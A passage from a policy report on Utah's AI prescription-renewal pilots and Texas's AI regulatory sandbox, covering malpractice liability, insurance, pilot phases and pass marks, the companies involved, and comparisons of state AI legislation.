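At $4 a renewal, a patient would have to renew more than 50 prescriptions in six months before the cap rose above $200. For almost everyone, the limit was $200, even after a long hospital stay. The clause about the doctor–patient relationship matters too, because a malpractice claim usually depends on one. Without that relationship, the defendant can argue that it owed the patient no professional duty of care.

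Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, had criticised these disclaimers in March in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Mello was otherwise fairly sympathetic to the pilot. Many patients struggle to reach or afford a physician, and Mello expected rural shortages and cuts to health coverage to make this worse. Doctors receive no payment for handling renewal requests by email, and many long-term prescriptions barely change. Mello therefore thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

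Mello was mainly concerned about accountability and evidence, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. There was little information on how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. Utah has since published some results and started an outside evaluation. Mello also warned that patients could lose a chance for preventive care. Physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other problems, according to Stanford Law School's summary of the commentary (2026). That loss is harder to fix, since the agreement does not specify how many times a patient may renew before seeing a clinician.

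In May, the AI office accepted the criticism of the terms. It proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists in the renewal service, and lift the damages cap for claims over renewals in the pilot. It also asked for similar changes to three other sections.

Doctronic appears to have changed at least some of the terms. In June the office told the medical board that there had been changes on liability, and its FAQ now says participating companies are "contractually prohibited from broadly disclaiming legal liability for medical harm". The FAQ does not mention damages caps, and the word "broadly" could still allow narrower disclaimers. The listed amendments to the Doctronic contract cover only the rule for entering phase two and the removal of two drugs, so the office may have imposed the ban on broad disclaimers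 through its general power to prescribe safeguards. A patient would need to check the current terms to know whether the $200 cap still applies.

### Whom could a patient sue?

Suppose Ellen has developed kidney disease and does not mention it to the AI, which renews her lisinopril. The drug raises her potassium to a dangerous level, and she goes to hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm. She could consider several claims:

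| Defendant | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Malpractice or negligence in renewing the drug or supervising the AI | Whether a company owes a doctor's duty of care for its software's decisions |
| Doctronic | Product liability for a defective design or inadequate warnings | Whether the AI is a product or a service |
| A physician who approved the renewal | Malpractice | Whether a careful physician with the same information would have refused |
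| A physician named on an order nobody reviewed | Malpractice or negligent supervision | Whether the physician owed a duty to a patient whose case they never saw |
| The pharmacist | Negligence in missing an obvious danger | The pharmacy may have had no sign of kidney disease |
| The state | Negligent oversight of the pilot | Governmental immunity, which blocks many such claims |

In a malpractice case, Ellen would have to show that a reasonably careful practitioner would have acted differently and that this would have prevented her injury. The AI office's memorandum defending the pilot implies that covering clinicians often renew lisinopril without checking a recent kidney test. If they do, Doctronic can argue that its AI met the usual standard. Ellen could reply that the AI, unlike those clinicians, could not open her record.

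A product liability claim would challenge the software's design. Ellen could argue, for example, that a safe renewal system would have required a recent kidney test. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, but that may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that an AI chatbot can be a product in a design defect claim, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) treats the case as a sign that AI companies face growing exposure to liability. But the decision does not bind Utah's courts, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it.

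The pilot's phases could also affect a failure-to-warn claim. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug or device manufacturer that has adequately warned the prescribing clinician has usually met its duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that this may still protect AI developers when a physician reviews the software's advice before it reaches the patient, although scholars doubt that a physician can serve as the intermediary if the AI's reasoning is opaque. When the AI advises patients directly, that protection is no longer justified. Etkin and Joralemon exclude Utah's pilot from their analysis because it raises separate questions about licensing and the corporate practice of medicine (the rules limiting how companies may provide medical care). By the same reasoning, though, Doctronic would have a better defence in phase one than in phase two.

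Doctronic's legal positions are also hard to reconcile. To avoid FDA oversight, it maintains that its AI practises medicine. In its old terms of service, however, it denied any doctor–patient relationship and any liability for malpractice. A patient's lawyer could cite the first position to challenge the second. If Doctronic instead told a court that it merely supplied software, that argument would strengthen the case for treating the AI as a product and a device.

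### What the insurance covers

The AI office requires companies in the pilots, before they enrol a patient, either to have professional liability and malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI or to self-insure. Doctronic says it has a "first-of-its-kind" malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

The requirement matters because an ordinary malpractice policy covers clinicians' errors, and an insurer might refuse to pay for a decision no clinician made. But the office's FAQ sets no minimum amount of coverage. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so patients may recover little if a young company fails. Liability insurance also normally pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, so the policy would have been almost worthless to an injured patient if a court had enforced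 Doctronic's old disclaimer.

Physicians who let the AI issue orders under their names also have reason to read the policy. Sheppard Mullin advised health care providers to examine their own legal exposure because the law on how humans and AI share responsibility is unsettled. The licensing division's promise not to discipline a named prescriber does not stop a patient from suing that person.

Courts have not decided who pays for an AI's mistaken renewal, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", Mello told Marketplace in June. She considered most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk and was more worried about scope creep, in which approving one limited use of AI quickly leads to much wider ones. Utah had just approved its second prescribing pilot, with Legion Health.

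## What else has Utah allowed AI to do?

Besides Doctronic, Utah has signed regulatory mitigation agreements with at least six companies, all in health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this is because clinical care is heavily regulated and AI tools have far outgrown the rules. None of the six companies appears to have published results from its pilot.

| Company | What the AI may do | Rule Utah relaxes | Status |
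|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Hold supportive conversations with teenagers | The licence requirement for mental health therapy | Announced in December 2024; phased introduction in schools |
| Dentacor | Help dental hygienists diagnose from X-rays | Supervision by a dentist | 12 months of relief granted |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | Licensing rules on telehealth renewals | Signed in March 2026; not begun by 2 December |
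| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and issue first prescriptions | Licensing rules on diagnosis and prescribing | Begun by early October 2026 |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Probably the same rules as for Doctronic | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic-floor therapy plans for women | Probably the licence requirement for physical therapists | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

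### ElizaChat and Dentacor

The AI office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app schools can offer to teenagers. The app holds guided conversations, encourages healthy ways of coping and looks for signs that a student needs help from a person. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat*, the app does not provide therapy, parents must consent, and high-risk cases go immediately to a trusted adult.

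Only a licensed professional may provide mental health therapy, but a conversation about exam stress can turn into one about depression. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to fix the problem if the app accidentally provides therapy. The company must also connect the student with a licensed therapist. This relief is much narrower than Doctronic's, because the state still expects ElizaChat to obey the rule and only gives it time to correct a lapse.

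The legislature passed its 2025 law on mental health chatbots a few months after the office announced the agreement. The pilot is unlikely to have produced much evidence by then, so lawmakers probably relied more on the office's wider study of AI in mental health.

Dentacor runs mobile dental hygiene clinics in shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing. Utah's supervision rules can limit how many patients such clinics treat, even for routine procedures, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Dentacor's pilot tests an AI tool that helps read dental X-rays. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the aim is to find out whether hygienists using the tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist.

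A licensed person therefore still sees every Dentacor patient, but does part of a more highly trained professional's job. The arrangement could help people who would otherwise see no dentist. It also makes missed problems harder to catch, since people in temporary housing may not return for a second examination. Because the tool analyses medical images, it does not qualify for the federal exemption for decision-support software.

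Zachary Boyd, the AI office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive that AI suits a clinician's most routine tasks, such as diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections. Diagnosing either one goes well beyond renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

### Legion Health

Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas, signed its agreement with Utah in mid-March 2026. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) named 13 drugs on Legion's formulary, mostly antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. The agreement excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium, and any drug that needs new lab work or heart monitoring before it can be safely renewed. Like Doctronic's AI, Legion's cannot start a drug or change a dose.

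The rules on patients are stricter than Doctronic's. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The AI must pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms.

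It is less clear how quickly a clinician would then act. TechRepublic reported that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 "business hours". With eight-hour days, that could mean three working days, which is far too long for a patient who has mentioned suicide. The office may have meant one working day, but the agreement should have made that clear.

The state justified the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health care, which it says leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, replied that the benefits "may be overstated", because only people already in treatment can use the service. Kious also feared that easy renewals would keep patients on drugs longer than they need them. The state argues that automating renewals frees clinicians to see other patients. That could happen eventually, but not in the first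 stage, when a clinician has to review every request.

Legion's price also weakens the cost argument for AI renewals. PYMNTS reported a charge of $19 a month, so a patient who subscribes continuously and renews one drug every 90 days would pay about $57 per renewal, compared with the $4 Doctronic charged.

On 2 December 2026, Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). The delay could shorten the trial. If the agreement's 12 months began at signing, as Doctronic's did, the first term will end in mid-March 2027, less than three months after a late-December launch.

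### How demanding is a 98% pass mark?

A licensed physician must review each of Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. TechRepublic described the reviewer as a Utah-licensed clinician, which could include a nurse practitioner. To advance, the AI must agree with the reviewers more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Reviewers then check the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. At that stage, the AI must agree with them more than 99% of the time, which allows at most nine disagreements.

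These thresholds would stop most mediocre systems. An AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. Even an AI with a true rate of 99% would fail the second stage slightly more often than it passed. The state's summary doesn't specify whether a company that fails may try again with a new batch of requests, which would give a weaker system more chances to pass by luck.

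Legion's marks look much higher than the 91% rate at which a first physician agreed with Doctronic's recommended renewals, but the figures are comparable only if both companies count agreement the same way. Neither the state's summary nor TechRepublic's account defines agreement for Legion. Legion might count only recommended renewals, include escalations, or count a renewal as agreement if either of two reviewers approved it. Under that last definition, Doctronic's rate was 97%, still below Legion's first mark. Doctronic might have passed if a physician's request for more information had not counted as disagreement, and Legion might count only outright rejections as disagreement.

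The definition also matters because even an excellent AI could not agree with Legion's reviewers 98% of the time if they agree with each other no more often than Doctronic's seem to. Legion's cases may be easier, since its patients are stable and its formulary is short. If they aren't, a system could reach 98% only under a generous definition of agreement, or because reviewers had become reluctant to object. Reviewers who work for the company would have a reason to be reluctant, because five objections could delay its move to the next stage.

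### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced its largest expansion of the programme, including agreements with Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. The Utah Department of Commerce presented the agreements, along with outside evaluators for the clinical pilots, as part of a new health care "pillar" in the state's Pro-Human AI Initiative.

Nolla's pilot goes furthest beyond Doctronic's, because its AI diagnoses a condition and issues the first prescription for it. The AI office calls this a care pathway pilot, in which the AI assesses a new complaint and recommends treatment from a fixed protocol. Adults in Utah can use Nolla's app to get creams and gels for acne without an office visit.

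According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the system works from photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from pre-approved treatments, including topical tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment. Dermatologists usually score that scale in whole numbers from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne, so the cut-off excludes severe cases but not moderate ones.

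Acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong choice of cream usually causes irritation or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can see whether the treatment works. But the photographs make Nolla's federal position weaker than Doctronic's, for the same reason that X-rays weaken Dentacor's.

Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. That figure predates any results from the Utah pilot. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the outside evaluators will be important.

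ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the pilot launched in September and will end on 5 October 2027. Under the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the 12 months start only once customers can use the AI and the company has notified the office. The end date suggests that the term began around 5 October 2026. Under this rule, a slow launch doesn't use up the trial, whereas it may for Legion.

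### August AI, Expect Fitness and the health systems

August AI makes a health companion app that will renew routine prescriptions. The AI office groups it with Doctronic and Legion, so it can continue only treatments that a physician has already ordered, and a physician must review each renewal until the company meets its benchmarks. The state will learn less about new uses of AI from a third renewal pilot than from Nolla's, but it could learn whether Doctronic's results apply to AI renewals in general or only to Doctronic's software, if the companies measure agreement the same way.

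Expect Fitness offers online physical therapy for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder, bowel and womb. Its AI will screen adult women for symptoms and design individual exercise and care plans. The agreement covers only conservative exercises and related tools, not drugs. The main safety risk is probably that the screening will miss a condition that causes pelvic pain or bleeding and that exercise will not treat.

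The office also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Bruce (2026) covered their decision to join in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, and KPCW reported in *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that the contracts involve testing tools and reporting back. The office lists neither system among the clinical pilots in its FAQ, which suggests that they joined mainly to evaluate AI and that the state has not relaxed any rules for them.

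Both have the clinical staff to do this well, but they also have ties to the office. Two members of its Healthcare AI Advisory Group work at the University of Utah and one works at Intermountain, according to the State of Utah slides. The same institution could help the office choose a pilot and later judge its results. Different people might do the two jobs, but the office should disclose any overlap.

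### How the stages compare

Doctronic, Legion and Nolla all begin with a clinician checking every order before it goes out. They differ in how many cases the clinician checks and how well the AI must do to advance.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician approves each order beforehand | 250 patients when signed; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
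| Pass mark | None in the signed agreement | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, under the office's standard for care pathway pilots |
| Clinician checks every order afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Pass mark | None in the signed agreement | More than 99% agreement | None reported |
| Later checks | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

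Nolla's AI gets about half as many full reviews as Legion's and has a lower pass mark, even though it makes new diagnoses. The low risk of the creams partly justifies these looser requirements. Clinicians may also disagree more over which acne treatment to choose than over whether to continue an antidepressant, which would make 98% an unrealistic target for Nolla.

Its ban on missed hard stops may protect patients better than any agreement rate. A hard stop is an automatic rule that blocks the AI, for example when a patient is pregnant. An agreement rate counts prescribing tretinoin to a pregnant woman the same as choosing a slightly weaker cream than the reviewer would have. The ban keeps the pilot in its first stage if the AI makes even one mistake like the tretinoin prescription.

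Accounts of Nolla's stages conflict. The patient figures in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology, which described approval by one physician in the first stage. In its FAQ, the AI office requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription at first and sets the 95% mark "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. It also describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. The office's answer covers care pathway pilots in general, so ASCO's account is probably the better guide to Nolla's patient limits. The company's protocol, which is part of its contract, takes precedence over both.

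### What Utah changed after Doctronic

The AI office now says it reviews proposals for clinical pilots in several steps before approving them. Its staff first assess the proposal's scope and risks. Independent clinicians and the office's advisory network then examine the evidence and safeguards, and the office presents the proposal to the medical board's AI working group and any other relevant licensing board. Applicants must revise their proposals in response, most of them several times.

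Legion cannot have gone through all of these steps before it signed its agreement in mid-March, a month before the Utah Medical Licensing Board complained about Doctronic and three months before the board discussed setting up a working group. The October agreements are a better test of the new process. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before its launch, and that practising physicians and dermatologists outside the company reviewed its plans.

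Utah also improved the contract. It bars Nolla from using terms that "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, so Nolla can't disclaim liability completely or set a damages cap like Doctronic's. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the office before launch.

Nolla's contract also protects the company better against new legislation, which could end Doctronic's relief retroactively. Nolla would keep its relief until the parties amend the contract or agree that they cannot.

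The rules on incidents are stricter too. Companies in care pathway pilots must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, while Doctronic's contract sets no deadline. The AI then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Nolla's contract is looser in other respects. Nolla may publicise its agreement without the written approval that Doctronic needs, as long as it does not imply state endorsement. It may also advertise products to people using its AI if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. This is odd for software that prescribes skin treatments, because patients could easily mistake an advertisement for medical advice.

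The new outside evaluators will review companies' decision logs and try to make the safeguards fail. Nolla's contract requires it to remove identifying details before sharing individual patients' data for this purpose. This protects privacy but makes it hard to match a decision to a later hospital visit, even if the hospital's health system is helping with the evaluation.

### Forty more proposals

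About 40 new proposals were awaiting evaluation in June 2026, and the AI office has not announced how many it expects to approve. Under its published process, the office involves outside reviewers, who can include licensing board members, only after a company submits an acceptable extended proposal.

The workload could still be heavy. If all 40 companies submitted extended proposals, these would typically total 800 to 2,000 pages before any revisions. Supervising ten new pilots would add 120 monthly data reports and 120 meetings a year.

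The office has so far excluded emergency care, unstable patients and conditions that need continuous monitoring from the pilots. This should rule out some proposals early, but reviewing the rest may require very different kinds of expertise. For instance, a psychiatrist can judge Legion's questions about mania but is a poor choice to assess Expect Fitness's exercises.

Public reporting could relieve some of the pressure by letting outside clinicians spot problems. Each company's quarterly public report should give the pilot's current phase, the date it entered each phase, and the results that justified the move, and should describe in general terms the cases where reviewers disagreed with the AI. Such a report from Doctronic would show whether any of its drug groups has left phase one. The reports would also let outsiders compare the three renewal pilots if the office required all three companies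 to define agreement the same way.

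## How does the Texas sandbox differ from Utah's?

Texas offers companies longer protection than Utah does and requires fewer reports. But a service like Doctronic's would probably need the consent of the Texas Medical Board, while Utah's medical board can only advise. This comparison rests largely on the two states' laws, because public sources as of early December 2026 name no company that has entered or applied to the Texas sandbox.

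The Texas sandbox is part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The House first passed it by 146 votes to 3, and the Senate by 31 to 0. Most of the act covers other matters. It bans certain uses of AI, has the attorney general enforce the bans, and creates an advisory council. The sandbox takes up one chapter, and the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, runs it.

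### Who approves a test?

Under chapter 553 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company needs approval from DIR and from every "applicable agency". These are the state bodies that would ordinarily regulate the company, and DIR decides which ones they are. The application must include:

- a detailed description of the AI system and its intended use
- an assessment of its benefits that covers the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety
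- a plan to limit any harm during the test
- proof that the company complies with federal laws on AI.

Utah also requires applicants to show technical ability and sufficient funds. The Texas act mentions neither, although DIR could add such questions to its form. Utah's standard for judging applications is lenient, but Texas gives officials none, so an agency there could approve a weak proposal or reject a strong one without violating the act.

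The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council advises on the sandbox but does not vote on applications, and it cannot make binding rules or overrule an agency. DIR must consult the council when it creates the sandbox. After that, the council receives reports, suggests improvements and can recommend a participant's removal. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The act lists seven fields in which members may have expertise, including data privacy and competition but not medicine.

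### What does the company gain?

A participant may test and deploy its system for up to 36 months "without being licensed or registered" under Texas law. The attorney general cannot bring charges against it for breaking a law that the state has waived, and state agencies cannot fine it or suspend its licence. This protection is broader than that in Doctronic's contract, in which only Utah's licensing division gives up its right to act. The Texas protection also continues after the test ends for anything that happened during the testing period.

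The act refers to laws "waived under this chapter" without listing them or specifying who waives them. DIR and the agencies presumably decide that when they approve a test. Their choice may be open to challenge, since the Texas constitution lets only the legislature suspend laws, and an opponent could argue that lawmakers cannot delegate that power to officials.

The act also does not bar local district attorneys, who bring most criminal prosecutions in Texas, from charging a participant. They would have no offence to prosecute if approval suspends the licensing law, but the company could still be prosecuted if approval only restrains state officials.

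Utah's amended law also allows three years in total, but a company must persuade the AI office to continue the pilot each year. A Texas company could test for the full three years without a yearly renewal decision. DIR may then extend the test if it finds "good cause". The Texas act doesn't limit the length or number of extensions or require the other agencies to approve them.

### Rules that Texas cannot waive

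Participants must still obey the act's own prohibitions. The Texas Legislature bars anyone from using AI to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate intentionally and unlawfully against a protected group, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bars building an AI system solely to infringe people's constitutional rights. Government bodies may not use AI for harmful social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care, normally by the day the service begins.

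These rules would do little to protect a patient from a bad renewal. Most forbid deliberate wrongdoing, and an AI that mistakenly renewed a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer would not break any of them.

In practice, the rules that matter for a renewal service are those on disclosure and consent. A company might scan patients' faces to verify their identities, and violating Texas's biometric privacy law also violates the act's prohibitions. The company would therefore have to inform patients and get their consent before capturing the scan for a commercial purpose, even if the state had waived other rules.

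The disclosure rule covers both health care services and "treatment". The act does not define treatment, but renewing a drug for high blood pressure is treatment on any ordinary reading. A company whose AI acted alone might still argue that it provides no health care service, because the act defines those services as ones that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides.

Before suing over a violation of the prohibitions, the attorney general must give the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents what it did, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. Continuing violations can cost up to $40,000 a day.

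### Reports and removal

Each participant must send DIR a quarterly report with performance figures, an update on how its system reduces risk, and feedback from consumers and others affected. Unlike Doctronic's contract, the act does not expressly require participants to report injuries.

DIR reports to the legislature once a year on the number of participants, the performance and impact of their systems, and any changes it recommends to the law. The public may see little else, because DIR must keep trade secrets and "other sensitive information" confidential, and the act does not require it to publish applications, conditions or quarterly reports. Utah, by contrast, publishes the agreement and the proposal.

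A Texas agency has the most power before a test begins, when it can refuse approval. After that, it can only recommend that DIR remove the participant, which it may do if the system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare, violates federal law, or violates a state law that still applies. The council can make the same recommendation. The act sets no deadline for DIR's decision and no procedure for emergency suspension. If the Texas Medical Board learned that an AI was renewing prescriptions dangerously, it might have to wait for DIR, a technology agency, to act. The board could try to avoid this by approving a test only on the condition that the board can stop it.

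| | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DIR and each agency that would normally regulate the company | The AI office and the agency that enforces the rule |
| What the state can waive | Licensing and other state rules, but not the act's own prohibitions | State rules that the agreement expressly names |
| How the state sets the terms | Through DIR's rules and the approvals; the act does not mention individual contracts | In a contract negotiated with each company |
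| Length | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Up to 12 months, with two extensions of up to 12 months each |
| Company's reports | Quarterly | Monthly, then quarterly, with an annual report |
| What the state publishes | The act requires only an annual report to the legislature | The agreement and the company's proposal |
| Professional boards | A veto if DIR counts the board as an applicable agency; only a recommendation once the test begins | Advice only |
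| Ending a test early | An agency or the council recommends removal to DIR | The AI office can end it at any time, for any reason |
| What a harmed person can do | Probably sue under ordinary law, since the sandbox chapter does not restrict private claims | Sue, because the contract preserves that right |

An injured patient in Texas could presumably still sue for negligence, because the sandbox chapter restrains only the attorney general and state agencies. The chapter on prohibitions, however, gives individuals no right to sue over a violation. A patient who was not told that an AI was involved could complain to the attorney general but could not claim damages under the act for the missing disclosure. The same clause refers to violations of "any other law", and a company might argue that those words protect it from other claims too. They more naturally mean that nobody can use the chapter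 as a basis for a claim under another law.

The act does not require participants to carry insurance or stop them from limiting their liability in their terms of service, as Doctronic did with its $200 cap. DIR or the other agencies would have to impose these protections.

### How would a renewal service fare in Texas?

If a company brought Doctronic's plan to Texas, DIR would first have to decide which agencies regulate the plan. The Texas Medical Board, most of whose members are physicians, licenses and disciplines the state's doctors, so it fits the definition of an applicable agency fairly well. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) lists the Medical Board among the source agencies for its cost estimate, which suggests that the state's budget staff thought the bill might affect the Medical Board.

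The Texas board would then be able to veto a pilot before it started. Utah's medical board could only ask the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and the state refused.

It could also approve the pilot with conditions, such as a shorter formulary or a physician's review of every order. The act contains no phases, pass marks or drug lists, so any safeguards like those in Utah's contracts would have to come from the company's own plan, DIR or the board.

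Doctronic's Utah contract protects physicians whose names appear on the AI's orders, but the Texas act protects only participants. In Texas, such a physician would probably have to join the application or get a promise from the board to be protected.

It is less clear whether the Texas State Board of Pharmacy would have to approve a test. A company that issues renewals is not a pharmacy, so DIR might decide that the board's approval is unnecessary. But pharmacists must make sure that a prescription is valid, and the act would not protect them unless they were participants too. If the board refused to recognise the AI's orders, the company could find no one willing to dispense the drugs, even with full protection from the state. A sensible applicant would seek the board's agreement even if DIR did not require it.

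Federal law could block the application. The company must prove that it complies with "applicable federal artificial intelligence laws and regulations", and the result would depend on how DIR read that phrase. Section 503(b), the federal rule on who may prescribe, does not mention AI. The medical device rules fit the phrase better because the FDA applies them to software. If DIR counted them, a company without FDA authorisation might have to show that it did not need any. Under a narrower reading, the company could enter the sandbox but might face the same issue later, since violating any federal law is a ground for recommending removal.

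The Texas scheme also makes one of the federal arguments harder to win. Section 503(b) requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and the sandbox is meant to let companies operate without a licence. Software that renewed prescriptions on its own under the Texas act would be openly unlicensed. The company would face less legal risk if a physician approved every order, as in Doctronic's first phase, but that version of the service least needs a sandbox.

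### What has happened so far?

In summer 2026, DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the agency's board that appointments to the council were still pending, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. DIR has to consult the council when it creates the sandbox. It must also adopt a rule setting out the application form, and there is no public sign that it has done so. The AI rules its board adopted in February instead set a code of ethics and minimum standards for government agencies' own use of AI, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

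Texas does have a working AI sandbox for the public sector, which is easy to confuse with this one. A separate law, Senate Bill 1964, created it, and six state agencies had begun to use it by the summer. Counsel Stack's *Texas § 2054.706* (2026) reproduces the provision, which lets eligible DIR customers test AI temporarily without complying fully with the usual regulations. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) announced the governor's eight appointments in November 2025, which were to that board, not the council.

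As of early December 2026, public sources show no applications, admissions, health care participants or reports to the legislature for the private-sector sandbox. DIR may not have opened it, or may have received applications without announcing them, so the lack of public records is not evidence that the scheme has failed or that companies do not want it. The first annual report may not be due yet, because the act sets no date for it and has been in force for less than a year. Legion Health, which already had patients in Texas, took its AI renewals to Utah, but that is weak evidence about the Texas design if Texas was not accepting applications.

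Money may be part of the explanation. Agencies don't have to carry out a duty under the act in any year for which the legislature hasn't specifically appropriated the funds. In May 2025, the Legislative Budget Board reported that DIR would need eight more employees, at about $1.1 million a year, and $3 million a year for technology, with $2 million for cloud hosting and computing and $1 million for audits and support. Each AI system in the sandbox could cost between $50,000 and $400,000. If that had to come out of the $1 million, DIR could afford between 2 and 20 systems a year, while Utah had about 40 proposals waiting in June 2026.

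The eight posts were for systems analysts, programmers, a technical writer, and specialists in compliance, contracts and programme management, but none was for a clinician. DIR could probably test whether a renewal system was secure, but it would need the Texas Medical Board or outside experts to judge whether the system's decisions were medically sound.

DIR has since asked for about $7.1 million for all its AI work in the 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, according to Industry Insider's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. That amount has to cover training, help for other agencies, support for the advisory bodies and both sandboxes. The 2025 estimate for DIR's duties under this act alone was about $8.1 million over two years, excluding employee benefits. DIR may therefore be planning a smaller private-sector sandbox or expecting the two sandboxes to share staff and computing.

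### Supporters and critics

The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* gives the supporters' case. Witnesses had warned lawmakers that unchecked AI might compromise private data, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers, and the bill was meant to address those dangers while giving companies somewhere to test new systems. The law firm Ogletree Deakins also saw value in letting companies experiment for up to three years without the risk of enforcement, but noted the administrative burden of taking part. Participants still face some risk, since the state can enforce any law it has not waived.

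Critics have mostly objected to the act as a whole. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* relayed a warning that paperwork favours large corporations with legal teams over small companies trying to enter the market. It also raised concerns about the act's cost and the uncertainty it might create for investors. Enforcement accounts for more of the cost than the sandbox does. Of the estimated $24.9 million over the first two years, about $15 million was for the attorney general's staff, expert witnesses and computer systems.

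The complaint about paperwork applies only partly to the Texas sandbox, because four reports a year are less work than Utah's monthly figures and meetings. Getting in is likely to be harder than reporting, since a company may need approval from several agencies and any one of them can refuse. A large company has the money to negotiate with DIR and two professional boards at once, but a start-up could run out of money before they answered. However, the veto would also give Texas physicians real influence over a pilot. If lawmakers removed it to help start-ups, Texas would move closer to the arrangement that Utah's medical board complained about.

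## What have other states chosen?

Nearly every state is considering laws on AI, but very few are creating a sandbox like Utah's or Texas's. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, counted 86 bills on private companies' use of AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025.

### What the counts cover

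Totals vary widely because each tracker counts something different. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* includes any bill related to AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, so its total is about a sixth as large. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts enacted laws and keeps those on data centres separate. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, gives a 2026 figure for all AI bills in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

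The law firm Manatt tracks bills that affect health care. Its *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities in Review* gives the totals for 2025, and *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) gives Manatt's figures for 2026.

| Source and period | What it counts | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2025 | All AI-related bills | 1,208 | 144 |
| Babwah Brennen, 2025 | AI laws, without those on data centres | No figure | 159 |
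| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 210 | 20 |
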